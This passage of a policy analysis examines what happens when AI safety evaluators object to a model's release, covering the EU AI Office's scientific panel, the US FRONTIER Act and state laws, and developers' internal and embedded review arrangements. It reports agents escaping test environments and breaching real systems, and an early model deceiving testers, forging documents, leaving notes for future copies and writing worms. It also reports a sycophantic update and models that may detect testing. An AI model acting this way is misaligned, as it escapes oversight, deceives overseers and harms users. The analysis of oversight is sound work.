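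An evaluator that remains unsatisfied has few formal options. The AI Office has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about its developer, but evaluators usually don't build such products. The whistleblower tool is probably the best fit, because it is open to contractors and others who work with a developer and lets them stay anonymous. An evaluator could also try to convince members of the panel, if its contract with the developer allows this.

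### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, and says it had previously been very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

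Accidents during the summer were a bigger challenge. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organizations during tests. The panel held a special meeting about these incidents on October 9.

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes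 seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

Panel members had contributed to those questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on November 23, they were still working out the scope of their first projects. The Commission's account doesn't mention an alert, and by early December there were no public reports of an alert, a formal evaluation, a fine or a court case under these powers.

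The panel's members got their questions to the two companies by talking to the AI Office, and an alert would have needed 31 votes to achieve much the same, so the absence of one doesn't show that the panel is timid. The informal route works as long as the AI Office agrees with the panel. An alert would become useful when they disagree, but nobody has tried one in that situation yet.

### Independence, resources and power

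Before the panel existed, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argued that national quotas would make it harder to find people who understand the most advanced models. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner wanted the Commission to choose independent evaluators who had tested such models, and doubted that every small country could supply one.

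The scientific panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Both organizations test frontier models. The panel's quotas depend on nationality, so a Swede working in California counts as Swedish. The people with the most relevant experience have often gained it by working with the developers. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The regulation doesn't specify whether members can vote on an alert about a model that their employer has tested, although the panel can cover this in its rules of procedure.

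Some members also have ties to the Commission, which has hired METR and other specialists to help it spot models that might evade human control, according to The Irish Times (2026). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Nothing suggests that these ties have influenced anyone. But the panel's most important job is to warn the AI Office when the office is missing something, and people who advise it may find that awkward.

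The Commission handles panel members' conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. It publishes their names, biographies and declarations. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the secretariat is supposed to manage any conflicts. This seems reasonable in such a small field, because excluding everyone who has had contact with developers would rule out many of the best candidates.

The panel's resources are a more serious problem. Members are paid only for work the AI Office has requested, so they apparently write alerts on their own initiative without pay. This gives them the least financial incentive to write the alerts that the AI Office would least welcome. The AI Office and the Commission's research center provide the secretariat, so the panel has no staff of its own.

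The Commission also has few ways to test models. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, several civil society groups complained that the strictest rules rely on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wants a team of evaluators with security clearance.

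The Commission has begun to respond by hiring outside specialists, holding a workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators need to be, and asking experts for advice on evaluators who work inside a developer. It is hard to tell whether this will be enough until the Commission evaluates a model against a developer's wishes.

The last criticism is that the panel cannot make the Commission act. The best defense of this limit is in the *Pfizer* judgment, where the court wrote that scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority, which belongs to institutions that answer to the Parliament and to national governments. By that reasoning, those institutions would also decide how much risk from a model is acceptable.

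This defense justifies leaving the decision to the Commission, but not letting it close an alert without explanation. The Commission could keep the final say and still have to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with sensitive details removed. It wrote the regulation and could add that requirement without changing the Act, although the member states would have to approve the amendment. Journalists, the European Parliament and other governments could then judge whether the Commission had answered its scientists, even if nobody could take the Commission to court.

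## United States frontier AI laws and bills: verifiers, emergency orders and appeals

American developers face no regulator with powers like the European Commission's, but several bills in Congress would create one. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private reviewers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model with an emergency order. An IVO's objection would not stop a model unless the Secretary or a court acted on it.

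### What an IVO would judge

The bill covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only "very large" developers need an IVO. These are developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers above a lower threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that they do. The largest developers need both the auditor and the IVO, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

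Under the definition of "good enough", the developer must reduce risk to the point where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

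This standard asks technical reviewers to make a value judgment, and it may be easy to meet. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000 people. If an IVO values each life at $10 million, roughly what American regulators use, the expected loss is

$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

Almost any commercially successful model would bring more benefit than that. If the disaster could kill 10 million people, the expected loss rises to $100 billion, and the model might fail. The result therefore depends heavily on how large a disaster the IVO considers. An IVO could also decide that multiplying probabilities by losses is the wrong way to assess catastrophes, but the bill includes no guidance on this. A developer could answer many objections by claiming larger benefits, without disputing the danger.

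### Thirty days from objection to stalemate

The IVO must report at least every six months. The bill then sets a timetable for the disagreement:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | IVO | Send its report to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, at the same time |
| Day 14 | Developer | Tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
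| 7 days after the reply | IVO | Give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| Day 30 | Developer | Send the Under Secretary a summary of the IVO's concerns, with its opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report |

If new information undermines an earlier report, the IVO must file a supplemental one within seven days, and the exchange that follows takes at most 21 days.

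This is far quicker than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board procedure, which can take well over a year. The IVO also sees more than most outside evaluators do now, because the developer must give it unredacted materials on request. The IVO must record any material limits on its access. Most unusually, the reviewer gets the last word in the exchange, so a developer cannot close an objection by calling its own answer sufficient.

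But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether the IVO or the developer is right. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's hacking tests would miss a dangerous model 60% of the time, and recommends repeating them with better tools. The developer replies that its tests are adequate. The IVO signs an opinion that they are not, and by day 30 the Under Secretary has both views. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the IVO's findings, which might settle the factual question. But the bill doesn't require this, the result would be another report, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

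The IVO's review isn't tied to model releases, either. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, but doesn't need an IVO's assessment first. If it releases a model just after one six-monthly report, the next scheduled one may be nearly six months away.

### Whether a developer has to make the corrections

The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, reply to it or publish its report. No clause plainly penalizes a developer that does all of this but declines to make the corrections, and none plainly forbids a developer from falling short of the standard the IVO measures it against.

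Two phrases suggest that the drafters wanted more. One sentence refers to the developer's "corrective action obligations", and another tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An Under Secretary could rely on these words to make some corrections compulsory. A developer would answer that the second phrase is about IVOs, since only they hold licenses. A court would now decide that question without deferring to the Under Secretary, so Congress would do better to settle it in the text.

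An objection that a developer has broken its own framework is stronger. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether to deploy a model, and the developer must comply with it. For example, a developer might promise not to release any model that passes a certain hacking test, and the auditor might find that it released one anyway. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, could then sue for penalties and an injunction ordering the developer to keep its promise. This gives developers a reason to promise little, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

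### Incentives and the supply of reviewers

The developer chooses its IVO, and the bill does not stop it from choosing a more agreeable one later. The bill forbids any payment to the annual auditor that depends on the results, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

The risk of losing its license, however, gives an IVO a reason to put objections in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. The license is the main thing an IVO stands to lose, because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless.

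This should make it harder for a developer to talk its IVO out of an objection. It may also lead IVOs to protect themselves by recording every doubt they can think of. The Under Secretary would then receive long lists of unresolved objections, with little to show which ones matter.

There may also be too few reviewers. An IVO needs people who understand the most advanced models, and it has to show that it is independent of the industry that employs most of them. Under the bill, the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, or later for a company that grows into the top tier. If no IVO qualifies, the duty never begins. If only one or two qualify, revoking a license could leave several developers without a reviewer, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to use the scheme's main sanction. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized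 work, which would help, and requires an annual report to Congress on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

### Emergency orders

An IVO that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

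The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and hand over the information behind it.

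A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The developer can apply to have an order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

The deadlines favor the developer when the government is slow. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts. The American AI Security Act, the bill that would have the National Security Agency review models before release, has a similar default when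 the government is late.

An order covers modified versions of the model and, unless it states otherwise, later models that a developer trains substantially on the original's outputs. Violating it can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. An order is much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but others who have already downloaded the model can keep using it.

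### Who can appeal

No court could review a provisional order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. For up to 45 days, a developer could contest the danger only at a hearing conducted by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The official who made the contested judgment would therefore also control its review, whereas Ellis Unger's appeal over eteplirsen went to a separate board and then to the Commissioner. A developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would decide whether it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing the case would not suspend the order. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and move quickly, because the order might expire first if the case lasted longer than 90 days.

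These rules seem reasonable for a real emergency, since six weeks off the market is a smaller loss than a catastrophe. They would be harder to justify if a Secretary used an order to punish a company. The company's best protection would then be that the order expires quickly and that a copy must go to Congress within three days.

An IVO has no appeal. The Secretary "may" issue an order after a referral, but need not reply to the IVO or explain a refusal. The Secretary's reports to Congress must list the orders issued but can omit the referrals declined. State attorneys general who have opted in would also receive the referrals, so people outside the federal government would know about them. These attorneys general could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules, but could not order a model off the market solely because it was dangerous. An outside group that sued the Secretary for failing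 to act would have to show standing, and would also face the difficulty that "may" makes issuing an order discretionary.

The bill exempts the Under Secretary's copies of the assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would rely mainly on the redacted report that the developer publishes. The duty to publish covers the regular assessment but not the supplemental reports or the IVO's later opinion on the developer's reply. Readers could therefore learn that an IVO had objected without learning whether the developer satisfied it. The developer also makes the redactions, although officials can ask the Under Secretary to review them.

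### Acting before the emergency

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more tools to act "upstream" and push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill, showing that a test was poor would not be enough to trigger action. The same is true of the EU panel's alerts, but the bill sets a higher bar because the danger must be imminent.

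The wording may give the Secretary more discretion than Fathom assumes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, this requires only that the risk be present or impending, even if the disaster itself is not. A model that could already help someone build a biological weapon might then qualify, even if nobody has tried. A developer would argue that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, and a court might well agree.

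If the narrow reading prevails, an IVO that cannot persuade a developer can either record its objection, which leads to no action, or call the risk imminent to get a decision. If the Under Secretary could also order a specific correction by a set date, with the same right to a hearing, the IVO would not be tempted to exaggerate the risk. In the hacking example, the Under Secretary could order new tests without anyone having to claim that an attack was imminent.

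### Rival federal proposals

The other proposals put the decision in different hands:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What happens while a reviewer's objection stands |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The model can go on sale and stay there |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, by recommending changes | The developer generally cannot release the model until it makes the changes |
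| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | A developer that has taken part can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model can go on sale and stay there |

Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to giving a reviewer a veto. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is less strict. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system, but they would not need a good result. The program would also give Congress evidence for designing a permanent system, so the bill leaves the response to a bad result to be decided later.

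Anthropic, a developer that any such law would regulate, has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The threshold for harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model.

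Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary stops the model while the developer waits for a judge to rule, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government has to persuade a judge first, and the model presumably stays available in the meantime. The draft therefore protects better against a Secretary who acts for political reasons, but worse against a fast-moving danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

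Developers have some reason to worry about government discretion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of export control restrictions, and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted them. The process involved no IVO, hearing or published finding. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would still allow restrictions on other grounds, so an administration might use export controls if it gave a different reason.

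Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They promise outside checks on developers, civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline resembles the FRONTIER Act in separating routine review from emergency powers, and may have the same gap between them. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. Senators from both parties have also been working on a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might introduce one within a week, and The News International reported in October that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted one.

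### What state laws do with an objection

States have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

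Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They do not have to hire an outside auditor, and no state official can order a model off the market because its safety case is weak. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public, for up to $1 million per violation. As in the FRONTIER Act, an objection therefore has legal force if the developer broke a promise, but very little if the promise was too weak.

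Two other California bills dealt with the reviewers themselves. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. A reviewer's refusal to certify a model would not have blocked it, but the developer would have gone without that defense. An unresolved objection would therefore have had a consequence even if no regulator ruled on it, though a small one for a developer that didn't expect to be sued. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. That could have made their objections more credible, but the bill attached no consequence to those objections.

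The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks, incident reports and an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

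In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and would have required annual outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and could give the public a false sense of security.

Either ban would have made reviewers' objections matter more, though neither gave reviewers a veto. Suppose an auditor under SB 1047 had written that a developer's tests would miss a dangerous model 60% of the time. The developer could still have released the model, but if the Attorney General sued, the report would have been evidence that the developer knew about the problem. An official could also have asked a judge to stop the release, without having to show an emergency. However, nobody would have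 known what counted as unreasonable until a court ruled. Developers might also have avoided commissioning frank criticism if it was optional, which was one reason to make the audits compulsory.

### What would happen to the state laws

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside review, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute this clause targets.

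The second area includes any state requirement that a developer get certification "or other approval" related to catastrophic risk before it releases a model. So the bill would not give an IVO the power to block a release, and it would forbid states to give anyone that power. A simple ban on unreasonable risk that requires no audit or certificate might survive, because it does not obviously fall into any of the three areas, though developers would contest that reading.

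An earlier draft limited the preemption of state laws to three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it in June, when a safety group was already complaining that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July text has no end date. In December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, still attributed the three-year limit to the bill and thought even that was too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His criticism applies more strongly to the July text.

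The bill may change a lot before a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, and as of early September the bill's last recorded action was its referral to two House committees in July. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

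Trahan's proposal would also replace the ban on state rules with a federal minimum. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on November 19 saying states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but had not released the full text ten days later. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wants one national standard because he thinks differing state rules are costly, particularly for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that Congress should instead match the strongest state protections.

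Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law that blocked any release while an auditor's objection was unresolved, but let the developer keep the objection secret, would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act on deployment but weaker on publication. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. If the blocking rule survived, a state could delay releases in a way the federal bill does not. If that state were California, a developer unwilling to release a model everywhere else first might have to resolve the objection before releasing it anywhere in the country.

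## What AI developers have done with outside and internal objections

American law mostly lets a developer release a model over a reviewer's objection, so the developer's own rules largely determine what happens to the objection. The biggest developers publish these rules in their safety frameworks.

### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards for a powerful model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee can accept or reject the recommendation and decides whether to release the model. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's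 criteria.

An internal objection can therefore reach people well above those who raised it, as it can at the FDA. The weak point is probably information, because the committee's members are outside directors who may hear about an objection mainly from the executives who rejected it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The versions in force in 2025 required them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust cannot order a model off the market, but it could eventually replace directors who let executives ignore serious objections. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

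Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the process that Buhl and colleagues described. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. But that body is part of the company, and the framework doesn't set out a way for staff to appeal its decision.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and "clear decision authority". The frameworks also promise outside reviewers very little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments to use external evaluations "as appropriate". The paper recommends that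 serious or unresolved concerns go to the board, or to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust.

### Four disagreements

In spring 2025, the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, using scenarios in which deception would help the model reach its goal. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading worms.

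Anthropic published this advice in the system card, the report that accompanied the model's release that May. It replied that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, and that it had since largely fixed the problem. It conceded that it had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on the final version, and relied instead on similar tests of its own. Apollo never checked the change, so outsiders had no independent confirmation that the objection no longer applied.

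In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers raised a much vaguer concern about an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, before its release. They thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, although the formal evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it on April 25. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company, which had no specific test for flattery, admitted that it had been wrong to release the update. It promised to block future releases over such qualitative concerns even when the metrics looked good.

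The testers were right, even though their objection was so vague that a court would probably let an agency dismiss it, and an executive looking at favorable data had an obvious reason to do the same. A rule that counts only quantified objections will miss problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. OpenAI's promise gives its testers more influence, but the company still decides which of their doubts are serious enough to stop a release.

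In early 2026 the evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by misusing its access to Anthropic's systems. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it disputed some of the support for that conclusion. It thought Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions were weaker evidence than the report implied, because the model might have detected that it was being tested. METR recommended more work on this problem and considered it plausible that minor misbehavior had gone unnoticed.

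METR accepted the claim but objected to the evidence for it. It accepted the claim partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that reassurance, so the same doubts about the tests would have mattered more. Since the model was already on sale, METR's criticisms could only affect later reports.

Only one of the four cases ended with a developer holding a model back. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Nobody has published a record of who inside OpenAI objected, or whether the executives and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. The decision is good evidence that a developer will delay a model when its own tests go badly, at least after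 a summer of public accidents, but much weaker evidence that it would give way to a reviewer whose tests it thought were wrong.

Employees who share their doubts with outsiders may be taking a risk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. At the NRC, a written directive permits employees to dissent. Developers' employees need a similarly clear rule about what they may tell evaluators, or most will say nothing out of caution.

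### How often developers respond

These cases are famous partly because somebody documented them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard, looked for a more general pattern. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

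| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

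A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The definition of a response is strict, which makes the 86% hard to interpret. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as unresponsive, and so might one that had already discovered the problem itself. For example, Anthropic described a fix in its answer to Apollo but also said that its own staff had seen similar behavior. The paper allows for this by claiming only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

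Even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have left the other 77, or 43% of the significant findings, without a specific response. The study's overall rate of missing responses is not directly comparable to the 22% of cases in which the FDA departed from its advisers. The FDA must make a decision that researchers can look up, but a developer can leave a finding unanswered, so that rate includes silence as well as refusal.

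The study also doesn't show how many findings were objections to a release. Many of the reports may have described faults that no reviewer thought serious enough to block one. Even so, the study shows that the public usually cannot find out whether a developer has dealt with an evaluator's warning, which is a problem whatever the developer did in private.

### What the developers promised in September

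After the summer's accidents, developers proposed three kinds of outside checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Six companies then signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an industry standards body.

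None of these is known to give an evaluator the power to delay a release:

| Arrangement | Power to delay a release | Way to appeal | Right to publish without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None reported | None reported | Yes, apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | None reported | None reported | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | None reported | OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution | Partly, with limits on confidential material and staff interviews |
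| External auditor under the accord | None reported | A board committee reviews the audit reports | None reported |
| Industry standards body | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Evaluators have gained most in their right to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.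 Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

That last right matters in a dispute because, if Anthropic redacted the evidence behind an objection, readers would at least know that METR thought the redaction unjustified. Most evaluators do not have these terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. An evaluator at the lowest level does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level for now.

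Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. An evaluator with that much to lose would find it hard to recommend against a release.

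OpenAI's program is more restrictive. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Their scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

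The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Stricter rules apply to anything Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI staff. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits the assessment.

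This is a reasonable protection against rumor, but it gives the developer some control over evidence about its own conduct. OpenAI also controls much of the access to that evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that when an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

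OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if it also covered a dispute about whether a model was safe to release, the public might learn of the objection only after the release.

#### The accord and its auditor

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The developer monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that monitoring. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether those controls work, and an independent board committee reviews the audit reports and enforces any remedies.

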